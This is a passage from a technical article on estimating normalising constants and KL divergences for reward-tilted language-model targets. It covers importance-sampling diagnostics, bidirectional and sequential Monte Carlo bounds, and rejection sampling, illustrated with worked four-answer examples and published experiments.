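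Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replace this range with an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. Over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges to 1 if and only if p(x)/q(x), for a text x drawn from the target, becomes negligible compared with the sample size. In the example, p(x)/q(x) is 25 for three quarters of the target's answers, so the sample must be much larger than 25.

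A calculation based on the variance of the weights can greatly overstate how many samples are needed. Matrenok and colleagues' figure of e^100 samples, in the previous section, comes from the variance. The forward KL from their target to the base model is 50 nats with a spread of 10, so the number needed is closer to e^50. Both numbers are too large to be practical, but in milder cases the difference can decide whether an estimate is feasible. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) makes the same comparison and concludes that exp(KL) can be a more accurate guide than the variance by an arbitrarily large factor.

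### Coverage profiles

A single average such as KL can be low even when a small group of texts has enormous ratios. Suppose that a tenth of the target's probability lies on texts with log(p(x)/q(x)) = 10, and that the proposal matches the target well elsewhere. The forward KL is only 0.9 nats, which suggests that two or three samples are enough. But the proposal generates one of those texts only about once in 220,000 draws, and until it does, the estimate of Z is 10 per cent too low.

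Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, base their theory on the whole range of ratios. The coverage profile gives, for each threshold M, the share of the target's probability on texts with a ratio of at least M:

Cov_M = probability under p that p(x)/q(x) ≥ M.

If the profile falls quickly to zero, the proposal generates nearly everything the target does at a reasonable rate. The integrated coverage, ICov_M, is the area under this profile from 0 to M. Estimating Z to within a fraction ε requires M/ε samples, up to a constant factor, where M is large enough that ICov_M/M ≤ ε.

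With the concentrated model as proposal, coverage is 1 up to M = 0.26, then 0.75 up to M = 25, and zero beyond that. The area under the coverage curve levels off at 18.8, so an accuracy of 10 per cent requires M = 188 and about 1,900 samples. With the base model as proposal, the largest ratio is 2 and the area levels off at 1.375, so the same accuracy requires about 140 samples.

Block and Shetty also prove a matching lower bound. For any proposal in which no single outcome has positive probability, there are targets for which no estimator can succeed with substantially fewer samples. A language model writing long texts meets this condition only approximately. The bound implies that, in general, applying a better formula to the same samples and weights cannot substantially reduce the number of samples needed.

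If we know only a divergence between the target and the proposal, the guarantee depends on how heavily that divergence penalises large ratios:

- A bound on total variation distance gives no guarantee for any finite sample. A TVD of 0.1 is compatible with a tenth of the target's probability lying on texts that the proposal never generates.
- A bound on KL gives a sample size of roughly exp(c·KL/ε)/ε, where c is a constant. This is exponential in KL/ε because, in the worst case, the whole divergence comes from a fraction ε of the target's texts, as in the example of the neglected tenth.
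- A bound on the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of p(x)/q(x) under the proposal, gives a sample size proportional to 1/ε².
- Divergences that penalise large ratios even more heavily still give 1/ε², which is the ordinary cost of estimating an average.

Block and Shetty's result for the KL case is consistent with Chatterjee and Diaconis's. It requires more samples because it covers every case with the given KL, whereas the smaller number applies when the log ratios lie close to their average.

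They also find that drawing an approximate sample from the target is strictly easier than estimating Z. In many other problems in computer science, the two tasks are about equally hard. To produce a text whose distribution is within TVD ε of the target, drawing about M log(1/ε) candidates from the proposal is enough, where M is the threshold at which coverage falls to about ε. That number depends on coverage at one threshold, while the number needed to estimate Z depends on the whole coverage profile up to M. In the four-answer example, with the base model as proposal and ε = 0.01, sampling takes about 10 candidates and estimating Z takes about 14,000, ignoring constants.

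None of this gives a practical stopping rule, because the coverage profile and KL(p‖q) both depend on the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that it is pointless to ask practitioners to calculate the sample size from properties of a distribution they are using importance sampling to study. In practice, people look for warning signs in the samples.

### Twenty identical answers

If we estimate Z from 20 of the concentrated model's own answers, there is a 54 per cent chance (0.97^20) that all 20 are C. In that case every weight is 0.5/0.97 = 0.52, so the estimate of Z is 0.52 instead of 2. The estimated reverse KL, log(mean of w) − mean of log w, is exactly 0, although the true value is 1.22. The same batch also gives 0 for forward KL and TVD, whose true values are 2.08 and 0.72. The concentrated model would then look like a perfect match, and better than the close model.

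The next most common outcome, at 34 per cent, is a batch with one answer other than C.

| Quantity | All 20 answers are C | One answer is not C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of Z | 0.52 | 2.99 | 2 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 1.53 | 1.22 |
| Standard error of Z | 0 | 2.47 | 1.89 |
| Effective sample size | 20 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The estimate of Z is unbiased because overestimates and underestimates cancel on average across batches. But no single batch of 20 samples gives a value near 2, and the most likely batch gives the most reassuring readings.

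Almost all of the error comes from the estimate of Z. With the true value of Z, the same 20 identical answers would give a reverse KL of 1.36, close to 1.22.

### Testing the warning signs

The standard error is the most familiar check. In the all-C batch it is zero, because the weights don't vary. Chatterjee and Diaconis show the same problem in a larger example. Their target is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and their proposal is the same count for a fair coin. Their theory suggests that between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand samples are needed. The estimated standard deviation was fairly small at every sample size from 1 to a million, including sizes at which the actual error was large. They also prove that, for any tolerance, a test based on the estimated variance will very probably pass by some sample size that doesn't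 depend on how far apart the target and proposal are. That size is astronomically large in their proof, so the result is an objection in principle to the test and doesn't predict when it will fail.

Effective sample size (ESS) converts the variation in the weights into an equivalent number of equally weighted samples:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n if all n weights are the same, and approaches 1 if one weight dominates. For a large sample, the ratio ESS/n approaches Z²/E_q[w²]. This is 4/5.5, or 73 per cent, with the base model as proposal. With the concentrated model it is 5 per cent, so 20 samples should have an ESS of about 1. But the all-C batch has an ESS of 20, because its 20 weights are all the same.

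*Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) explains that an ESS computed from a model's own samples is insensitive to mode collapse. It proposes instead averaging the weights over samples from the target, which include the texts that the model has dropped. *Sampling U(1) gauge theory using a re-trainable conditional flow-based model* (2023) gives an experimental example from physics. It trained two normalising flows, which are neural networks that we can both sample and score, as we can a language model. One was trained on reverse KL and the other on forward KL, each until its ESS reached 50 per cent. Only the flow trained on reverse KL had collapsed, which was revealed by comparing log-likelihoods on the flow's samples with those on the target's samples.

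The Pareto tail index can indicate whether weights larger than those already observed are likely. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for upper tails, to the largest of the n weights (n/5 or 3√n of them, whichever is smaller). The index is the fitted shape parameter k, which is higher for heavier tails. The variance of the weights is finite if k is below 0.5, and the mean is infinite if k is 1 or more. In their simulations, estimates were usable for k up to about 0.7, and they recommend that software warn the user above that value.

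In the all-C batch the four largest weights are identical, so there is no tail to fit and k is undefined. This happens only because the example is so small, though a careful user might take it as a warning. A real model that had collapsed onto one kind of answer would still phrase it in many ways, with slightly different weights. If those weights had a light tail, k would be low and the check would pass, because k is extrapolated from the weights in the sample and the weights of a dropped mode may form a separate cluster far above them. Small batches also weaken the check, because Vehtari and colleagues stabilise the estimate by pulling k towards 0.5 with a strength equivalent to 10 observations. With only four tail weights, the raw k has to exceed 1.2 before the adjusted k exceeds 0.7.

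Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check. They average the largest weight's share of the total over many batches and suggest comparing it with a threshold such as 0.01. In the all-C batch the share is 0.05, the lowest possible value for 20 samples. Averaged over batches it is 0.36, because in a third of them a single weight makes up 84 per cent of the total. The average therefore detects the problem, but it requires many more samples than the estimate does. They also give a case in which the check fails, where the proposal is uniform over N points and the target puts just over half of its probability on one of them. If N is a million and the batch size is 1,000, the averaged share is about 0.002, well below the threshold, but the estimate of Z is nearly always half the true value.

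Agreement between runs has the same weakness, because runs agree more closely the more completely the model has dropped part of the target. About 30 per cent of the time, two independent batches of 20 samples from the concentrated model both contain only C and give the same estimate, 0.52. Ten batches would almost certainly not all agree. But if the model gave A, B and D a probability of 0.0001 each, as in the more extreme version in the first section, ten batches of 20 would all be identical 94 per cent of the time.

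These checks can all detect a proposal that occasionally generates the important texts, because a few large weights then appear in the sample, but none can reliably detect a proposal that almost never generates them. Passing the checks is therefore only weak evidence that an estimate has worked, although a bad result is good evidence that it has failed.

The problem can be detected directly with samples from the target. In *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023) studied physical systems whose distributions have the form P(x)/Z, with two equally likely modes. They estimated Z first as the average of P/π over samples from the flow π, and then from target samples, over which the average of π/P is 1/Z. The first estimate divided by the second measures the share of the target's probability that the flow effectively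 covers. This share was about 0.5 for a flow that had dropped one of the two modes. The error bars on many of their flow-based estimates were too small to see in the plots, even where the estimates were badly wrong.

In the four-answer example, the all-C batch from the model gives an estimate of 0.52, and a large target sample gives 2. Dividing the first by the second gives a measured share of 0.26, close to C's actual share of the target's probability, which is a quarter. Target samples can also bound the estimate from above, as the next section explains.

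### Safer proposals

The simplest remedy is to estimate Z from the base model's samples and use the trained model's samples only for the rest of the reverse KL formula. The weights on the base model's samples cannot exceed exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward. They don't depend on the trained model, so a collapse in training cannot distort the estimate of Z. In the example, 20 base-model answers give Z with a standard error of 0.27, or about 14 per cent.

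Sampling from the base model works as long as the target is not too far from it. When KL(p‖a) is 20 nats, the estimate needs hundreds of millions of samples from the base model, and a trained model that has learned to produce high-reward texts may be a far better proposal. For filters, Beh and colleagues prove that if a new proposal's forward KL from the target is much smaller than the base model's, the new proposal works whenever simple sampling from the base model does. But if the new proposal passes the filter far less often than the base model, it fails at some sample sizes where the base model succeeds.

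A mixture combines the two. For each sample, toss a fair coin to choose between the base model and the trained model, generate a text x from the chosen one, and give it the weight

P(x) / (½a(x) + ½π(x)).

The denominator is at least half of a(x) and at least half of π(x), so the weight is at most twice what either proposal alone would give. KL(p‖q) for the mixture is therefore at most log 2 above the smaller of the two separate divergences. By the exponential rule, the mixture needs at most about twice as many samples as the better of its two parts, and we don't need to know in advance which one that is. However, both models must score every text, which adds computation.

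| Proposal | Largest weight | ESS per 100 samples | Standard error of Z, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 73 | 0.12 |
| Concentrated | 50 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Base and concentrated | 7.4 | 57 | 0.18 |
| Close | 2.5 | 96 | 0.04 |
| Base and close | 3.1 | 87 | 0.08 |

In both cases, the mixture is less accurate than the better proposal but avoids the large error of relying on the concentrated model. Chatterjee and Diaconis credit Hesterberg with suggesting mixtures, and Owen and Zhou with combining them with control variates. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn that a later version, which adapts the proposal as it runs, relies on the empirical variance and so has the same faults.

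A mixture can still miss a dropped mode if the base model rarely samples it. Suppose that one base-model text in 1,000 passes a filter, that the passing texts fall into two equally likely kinds, and that the trained model writes only one kind. In 1,000 draws from the mixture, about 500 come from the base model, and there is a 78 per cent chance that none of them is a passing text of the dropped kind. If none is, the estimate of Z is about half the true value, yet ESS would be around 500, which is too high to suggest a problem.

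The same approach extends to samples pooled from several models, as in the running mean that Korbak and colleagues kept during training, but the error depends on how the weights are computed. With 20 answers from the base model and 20 from the concentrated model, the average of the 40 weights has a standard error of 0.95 if each answer's weight uses only the probability from the model that wrote it. The standard error falls to 0.23 if every weight uses the average of the two models' probabilities, as in the mixture formula. Pooling adds little if all the models have dropped the same texts, which is likely for versions saved late in one training run. Earlier versions and the base model add more.

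Making the estimator more robust to extreme weights can make the estimate worse. Block and Shetty's upper bound uses the median of means, which splits the samples into groups, averages the weights in each group and takes the median of those averages. This works if each group is large enough to give a reasonable estimate. With groups of 20 from the concentrated model, 54 per cent of the groups give 0.52, so the median converges to 0.52 as the number of groups grows.

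### What N samples cannot establish

Suppose we know the distribution p completely but know q only through N samples, and we want a lower bound on KL(p‖q) that holds with high confidence for any q. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that any method that meets this requirement will, with high probability, give a bound no greater than log N. This limit is 3.0 nats for 20 samples and 9.2 nats for 10,000, and a guarantee of 20 nats would take about 500 million samples.

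The proof also uses a mixture, replacing q with a distribution that draws from q with probability 1 − 1/N and from p with probability 1/N. The forward KL from p to this mixture is at most log N, because the mixture gives every text at least 1/N of its probability under p. But with probability at least one quarter, all N samples from the mixture come from q and cannot be distinguished from samples of q itself. A method that reported more than log N for q would therefore also report more than log N for the mixture, too often to be valid.

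The theorem applies directly to a trained model when we can sample text from it but can't get its probabilities. When we can compute π(x), a few texts from the target are enough to reveal a large forward KL, because π(x) is tiny on the texts that the model has stopped producing. The per-prompt estimates in the previous section can't exceed log M, but for a different reason. They use the model's probabilities only on texts that the model wrote.

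A related argument applies even when we can score every text. McAllester and Stratos note that an event with probability 1/N or less has at least a one in four chance of never appearing in N samples. A set of texts this rare under the trained model could have any total unnormalised score P, so Z could be far larger than the estimate. We can use the model's own samples to support a claim that Z is at least a certain size, but we cannot rule out a much larger Z without some independent limit on the weights. Reverse KL contains +log Z, so we cannot guarantee from these samples alone that the model is close to the target.

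## How can the estimate be bounded from above and below?

An estimate of log Z from a model's own samples is usually too low, and those samples alone don't bound the error. With one exact sample from the target, we can compute a second estimate that is too high on average. The true value lies between the two averages. If they are close, we know log Z well enough to use it in the KL formulas.

### Two bounds from single samples

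An earlier section showed that the average of log(P(x)/q(x)) over the proposal's texts is log Z − KL(q‖p). KL divergence is never negative, so this average is a lower bound on log Z. Now take the average of the same quantity over the target's texts. Since P(x) = Z p(x),

E_p[log(P(x)/q(x))] = log Z + KL(p‖q),

which is an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q), the sum of both KL directions.

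In the four-answer example, log Z is 0.69. With the base model as proposal and β = 1, log(P/a) equals the reward, so the lower bound is the base model's mean reward and the upper bound is the target's mean reward.

| Proposal | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Close | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Concentrated | −0.53 | 2.77 | 3.29 |

The concentrated model's upper bound is high because of the answers it has dropped. Three quarters of the target's samples are A, B or D, and log(P/π) is 3.91 for each of them. In the previous section, a batch of 20 identical C answers gave a reverse KL of zero and did not clearly reveal the problem, but a single sample from the target would have a 75 per cent chance of revealing it.

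These bounds hold for averages, so a single estimate can fall on the wrong side of log Z. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, show that large errors of this kind are rare. The probability that a lower estimate exceeds log Z by more than b nats is less than e^(−b), and the same limit applies to an upper estimate that falls below log Z by more than b nats. For 5 nats the limit is 0.7 per cent. Smaller errors can be common. If the one target sample is C, the concentrated model's upper estimate is −0.66, which is 1.36 nats too low. This happens a quarter of the time, so averaging over several target samples is safer.

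The proposal used to bound log Z can differ from the model we want to measure. For example, using the base model as the proposal puts log Z between 0.52 and 0.87, and we can use these bounds to measure the concentrated model. Its reverse KL is log Z minus the average of log(P/π) over its own texts. That average is −0.53, so the reverse KL is between 1.05 and 1.39 (the true value is 1.22). Its forward KL is the average of log(P/π) over the target's texts minus log Z. That average is 2.77, so the forward KL is between 1.90 and 2.25 (the true value is 2.08).

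### Tightening the bounds with more samples

Both bounds improve if we average K importance weights before taking the logarithm. For the lower bound, we draw all K texts from the proposal. For the upper bound, we replace one randomly chosen text with an exact target sample. We then repeat each procedure and average the logarithms.

To see why the second average is an upper bound, compare the probability of the same batch under the two procedures. Replacing one text at random multiplies the batch's probability by

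(1/K) Σ p(x_i)/q(x_i) = Ẑ/Z.

So Ẑ/Z is the ratio of two probability distributions over batches. Its average logarithm is minus a KL divergence when the batches come from the first procedure, and plus a KL divergence when they come from the second. With K = 1, this reduces to the earlier pair of bounds.

| Proposal | K = 1 | K = 20 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.52 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.69 to 0.69 |
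| Concentrated | −0.53 to 2.77 | 0.22 to 1.10 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

The concentrated model needs about 1,000 samples to match what the base model achieves with 20. A poor proposal still requires exponentially many samples, but a wide gap between the bounds shows when there are too few.

When K is above 1, the gap limits the distance between a sampler and the target, and no longer limits the model's own distance. The sampler draws K texts from the model and keeps one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. With 20 answers from the concentrated model, it outputs C 61 per cent of the time and each of the other answers 13 per cent of the time. Its two KL divergences from the target sum to 0.55, while the gap in the table is 0.88. The gap is larger because it also counts differences in the 19 discarded texts.

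### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

The two-sided approach comes from Bayesian statistics, where Z is the probability that a model assigns to its data. Grosse and colleagues wanted reliable values of log Z for testing other estimators. They explain informally that upper bounds are harder because they require showing that no more probability lies elsewhere, while a lower bound only requires finding regions with a lot of probability.

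Nicoli and colleagues estimated 1/Z by averaging π/P over target samples. Statisticians call the inverse of this average the harmonic mean estimator, and its logarithm gives an upper bound on log Z. The bound can be extremely loose because it covers the whole distance from target to proposal in one step.

Bidirectional Monte Carlo replaces the single step with many small ones. One version uses annealed importance sampling, which moves through a series of distributions from one that is easy to sample to the target. For a reward-tilted target, these could be proportional to a(x) exp(λr(x)/β), with λ rising from 0 to 1. The forward run starts with a base-model sample. At each step it multiplies the sample's weight by the ratio of the new score to the old one, then randomly alters the sample in a way that leaves the current distribution unchanged. The final weight is an unbiased estimate of Z,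 so its logarithm gives a lower bound on log Z. The reverse run starts with an exact target sample and lowers λ from 1 to 0. Its final weight is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so minus its logarithm gives an upper bound. The two bounds converge as the number of steps increases.

In the 2015 paper, the gap bounded the reverse KL divergence of the forward run's samples from above. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, extended the proof to the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. A small gap therefore rules out a large divergence in either direction.

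### Where an exact target sample can come from

One source is rejection sampling, which the next section covers.

The other source is data simulated from the model. In a Bayesian model, we can draw parameters from the prior and then generate a dataset from them. Those parameters are an exact sample from the posterior for that dataset, because drawing parameters first and data second gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then the parameters from the posterior.

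The same idea works for infilling, where a language model has to write the middle of a text whose ending is fixed. If the base model writes 25 tokens after a prompt and we treat the last 10 as the required ending, the first 15 are an exact sample from the distribution of middles given that ending. This takes almost no compute, but we cannot choose the ending, and we get only one exact sample for each.

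It does not help with a fixed reward. Suppose the reward is the log probability that a classifier calls a text toxic, and β = 1. We could generate a text, toss a coin that lands heads with that probability, and treat heads as the observed data. But the target requires heads, so we would have to keep generating texts until the coin landed heads, which is rejection sampling again.

Approximate target samples aren't a safe substitute for exact ones. If we used the concentrated model's own answers in place of target samples, both averages would be −0.53. The gap would be zero even though both bounds would be 1.22 nats below the true value. Grosse and colleagues warn of the same problem with samplers that have missed an important mode.

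Without an exact target sample, we still have the lower bound, which can prove that a model is far from the target. Twenty base-model answers give a lower bound of 0.68 on log Z, so the concentrated model's reverse KL must be at least 0.68 + 0.53 = 1.21.

A known limit on the weights gives a crude upper bound on log Z. No answer in the example has a reward above 1.39, so log Z is at most 1.39 and the concentrated model's reverse KL is at most 1.91. For a filter, Z is the pass rate, so a standard confidence interval for a proportion bounds it. If none of 10,000 base-model texts passes, then with 95 per cent confidence the pass rate is below about 0.03 per cent, so log Z is below −8.1.

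One can also test the sampler on a similar problem for which exact samples exist. Grosse and colleagues propose a protocol for doing this with Bayesian models. It estimates the model's settings from real data, simulates new datasets with those settings, measures the gap on the simulated data, and checks that the sampler behaves consistently on both kinds of data. For a language model, one could measure the gap on a looser filter that more samples pass. This gives some evidence about the gap on the stricter filter but doesn't bound it.

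### Sequential Monte Carlo for text

Annealing requires random changes to complete texts, which are awkward to make with a model that generates text from left to right. Sequential Monte Carlo instead builds texts one token at a time and shifts computation towards promising partial texts. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply this method to reward-tilted targets and derive upper and lower bounds.

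The reward exists only for complete texts, so the method needs some other score for a partial text. This score is the twist. The ideal twist is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over all the ways in which the base model might complete the partial text. It is too expensive to compute exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Extend each of K partial texts by one token drawn from the proposal.
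2. Give each text an incremental weight. This is the base model's probability for the new token divided by the proposal's probability for it, multiplied by the twist of the longer text and divided by the twist of the shorter one.
3. Resample by drawing K texts from the current set with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Texts with high weights are likely to be copied and texts with low weights tend to disappear.
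4. Repeat until the texts are complete, using the real value of exp(r(x)/β) instead of the twist at the last token.
5. Average the K weights at each step and multiply these averages together to estimate Z.

Suppose each answer in the four-answer example has two tokens, and that A and B share one first token while C and D share another. The base model chooses the first token of A and B with probability 0.75 and that of C and D with probability 0.25. The ideal twist is 1.33 for the first token of A and B and 4 for that of C and D. Multiplying each twist by the base model's probability for that token gives 1, so after resampling, about half the partial texts start with each token, as in the target. The average weight is 2 at the first step and 1 at the second, and the product of these averages is Z.

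Poor twists make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the last step uses the real reward. Good twists can also improve the proposal. If the model chooses each token with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the twist, perfect twists produce exact samples from the target. Zhao and colleagues call this way of choosing tokens the twist-induced proposal.

To get an upper bound, the algorithm reserves one of the K places for an exact target sample. That place receives the sample's tokens one by one, and resampling always keeps its text. The other K − 1 places work as usual, and may receive copies of the target sample if its weight is high. The average logarithm of the resulting estimate is at least log Z. If there is no resampling before the end, both bounds reduce to the K-sample bounds for ordinary importance sampling.

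### Tests on small language models

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues had TinyStories, a small model that generates children's stories, produce 10 tokens after "Once upon a time, there was a". The target distribution included only continuations that a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find one. They compared ordinary importance sampling with sequential Monte Carlo, using two proposals for each, and repeated every measurement 20 times with different target samples.

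With the base model as proposal, ordinary importance sampling generally found no passing texts. Its lower bound on log Z was about −36, roughly the logarithm of the constant 10^−16 that the code added to avoid computing log 0. Sequential Monte Carlo with the same proposal eventually reached tight bounds as K grew. The twist-induced proposal reached them with a K orders of magnitude smaller. With this proposal, resampling made no visible difference because the proposal already contained the information in the twists.

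The second set of experiments measured how far several trained models were from their targets in both KL directions, on three tasks:

- **Toxicity.** TinyStories wrote 20 tokens, and the target multiplied the base model's probability by the classifier's probability that the text was toxic.
- **Sentiment.** GPT-2 Medium wrote 10 tokens after "I bought this", with a similar target for one-star reviews.
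- **Infilling.** TinyStories wrote 15 tokens that had to lead into 10 given ones. The results are averages over 2,000 different endings.

Two of the methods trained a proposal directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduces reverse KL, and distributional policy gradient (DPG) reduces forward KL. The other four learned twists, which Zhao and colleagues evaluated through the twist-induced proposal. Their own contrastive method raises the twist on partial texts that are likely under the target and lowers it on partial texts to which the current twists give too much probability. A reinforcement learning method trains each twist to match the average twist one token later. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish partial texts of the target from those of the base model, and FUDGE predicts from a partial text whether the finished text will have the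 desired property.

For toxicity and sentiment, the team bounded log Z using 500 samples from each learned proposal and took the midpoint of the bounds. They then used the median of these midpoints over all methods and training runs as a common value of log Z. They estimated the remaining averages from 2,000 samples from each model and 2,000 exact target samples. Collecting the exact samples took several hours for toxicity and less than an hour for sentiment.

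| Method | Toxicity, reverse | Toxicity, forward | Sentiment, reverse | Sentiment, forward | Infilling, reverse | Infilling, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Reinforcement learning twists | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
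| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

On toxicity, PPO has the lowest reverse KL, but the contrastive method has the lowest forward KL and PPO only the third-lowest. Each method does best on the KL direction that its training reduces, and the differences are larger than the reported 95 per cent confidence intervals. An error in the shared value of log Z would shift every value in a column by the same amount, so it wouldn't change the ranking within that column.

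PPO has no such advantage on the other tasks. On sentiment, it has the highest average KL in both directions, although its reverse KL is uncertain by ±0.31 across training runs. On infilling, its forward KL is almost three times that of DPG. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because DPG learned from exact target samples, which are easy to obtain for infilling, while PPO learned only from its own outputs. PPO's forward KL is also high on a much easier version of the task, with two tokens to write and one given. It is 1.09, compared with 0.25 for the contrastive method, although their reverse KLs are close, at 0.52 and 0.47.

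The infilling figures also show why the choice of proposal matters. The exponential rule gives about 130 samples for a forward KL of 4.90 and about 1.3 million for one of 14.07. Zhao and colleagues bounded log Z for this task with 500 samples per ending from the DPG model and describe the bounds as relatively tight. The same number of samples from the PPO model would probably have left a wide gap between the bounds.

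They also tested training on exact target samples instead of reweighted approximations. With the same number of samples, this reduced DPG's forward KL from 2.48 to 1.50 on toxicity and from 0.69 to 0.58 on sentiment. The contrastive method improved on toxicity but not on sentiment. Training with exact samples was much slower because it required rejection sampling.

All of these texts are at most 20 tokens long, and the team chose the toxicity and sentiment targets so that rejection sampling was feasible. When they strengthened the tilt by raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power (β = 0.1 in the notation used here), they could no longer obtain exact samples, so they had no upper bound on log Z and could only show example texts. One was a coherent story about a girl who hurts her thumb, which the classifier rated about 88 per cent likely to be toxic. The example shows that the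 method can produce high-reward text under a strong tilt, but not how close its output distribution is to the target.

### Ranking samplers without an upper bound

The lower bound alone may be enough to compare samplers on the same problem. Log Z cancels in the comparison, so the sampler with the higher lower bound has the smaller divergence from the target. For a sampler that draws several texts and keeps one, this divergence includes the discarded texts, so the ranking could be wrong when two samplers are close.

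*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether samplers closer to the target also do better on practical tasks. The tasks were writing Python code for data science, translating questions into database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. The target multiplies the base model's probability by scores from checks such as running the code on a test case. Grammar checks that take little compute restrict the choice of each token. This restriction alone distorts the distribution, because it can lead the model to begin a text that has no good continuation, so the importance weights include a correction. Checks that take more compute serve as hand-written twists, which need no training.

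The method let small open models outperform models more than eight times larger. It also did better than methods that apply the checks only to finished texts, while using 5 to 10 times fewer samples. Loula and colleagues estimated each method's KL divergence from the target and found that, within each problem, the best-performing methods were closer to the target. They conclude that the better approximation drives the improvement.

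Their ablations support this, since performance depended on the weight correction, the computationally intensive checks and the resampling, which are all meant to bring the output closer to the target. But the target in these tasks gives higher probability to outputs that pass checks related to correctness, so a sampler closer to it should also be more accurate. This may not hold when the reward is flawed.

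## What does an acceptance rate say about fidelity?

Rejection sampling turns samples from a proposal into exact samples from the target by discarding some of them. The acceptance rate, the share of samples kept, is easy to measure. It depends on how close the proposal is to the target, but also on the rule for discarding samples. For the same model and target, one rule can keep 98 per cent of the samples and another only 2 per cent.

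### Rejection sampling with a known bound

Suppose we know a number M that the importance weight P(x)/q(x) never exceeds. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Draw a text x from the proposal q.
2. Accept it with probability P(x)/(M q(x)).
3. If it fails, go back to step 1.

A single round outputs text x with probability q(x) · P(x)/(M q(x)) = P(x)/M. The proposal q cancels, so the accepted texts follow the target exactly. Summing P(x)/M over all texts gives the acceptance rate, Z/M.

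In the four-answer example, the base model's weights are 1, 2, 4 and 4, so M is 4. The sampler accepts A a quarter of the time, B half the time, and C and D always. Each answer is proposed and accepted in 12.5 per cent of rounds, so the acceptance rate is 50 per cent. When the concentrated model is the proposal, M is 50. The sampler always accepts A, B and D but accepts C about once in every 100 times it is proposed, and the acceptance rate is 4 per cent.

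If M is a valid bound, the acceptance rate puts an upper limit on the model's distance from the target. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is never more than M/Z. The forward KL is the average logarithm of this ratio under the target, so it is at most log(M/Z), which equals minus the log of the acceptance rate. Similarly, TVD is at most 1 minus the acceptance rate.

| Proposal | Acceptance rate | Limit on forward KL | Forward KL | Limit on TVD | TVD |
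|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Close | 80% | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Concentrated | 4% | 3.22 | 2.08 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

A high acceptance rate proves that the proposal is close to the target, but a low one doesn't prove that it is far away, because a single text can determine M, the bound on the ratio of target to proposal probability. For example, a model might match the target except on one text, which has a target probability of one in a million and which the model writes a thousand times too rarely. The acceptance rate would then be 0.1 per cent, even though the TVD would be only about one in a million.

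All of this requires a valid M. For the base model, exp(r_max/β) is valid if the reward has a known maximum r_max. For a trained model, M must be at least as large as the largest value of P(x)/π(x) over all texts, and the ratio is largest for texts the model has dropped. In the earlier batch of 20 identical C answers, the largest weight was 0.52. A sampler using M = 0.52 would accept everything the concentrated model writes, leaving its distribution uncorrected.

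Rejection sampling from the base model can be slow. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for rewards between 0 and R_max, the number of proposals grows like exp(R_max/β), but this is the worst case. With β = 0.1 in the four-answer example, exp(r_max/β) is about a million, but the acceptance rate is 25 per cent because a quarter of the base model's answers already have the highest reward. In general, if M = exp(r_max/β), the average number of proposals per accepted text is at most 1 divided by the base model's probability of writing a text with the maximum reward. The number of proposals grows exponentially only when such texts are rare, or when the reward has a theoretical maximum that texts almost never reach.

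### Sampling without a known bound

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, drop the requirement that M be a bound. In their method, quasi-rejection sampling, M is a cutoff that can be any positive number (they call it β), and the acceptance probability in step 2 becomes

min(1, P(x)/(M q(x))).

Grover, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Rejection Sampling*, had already used a smoothed version of this rule to approximate Bayesian posteriors. They proved that stricter rejection always lowers the sampler's reverse KL to the target, though it also takes more computation.

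One round now outputs x with probability P_M(x)/M, where P_M(x) is the smaller of P(x) and M q(x). If Z_M is the sum of P_M over all texts, the acceptance rate is Z_M/M and the output distribution is P_M(x)/Z_M. Texts with weights up to M keep the right proportions to one another. Texts with larger weights come out too rarely relative to these, because their acceptance probability is capped at 1.

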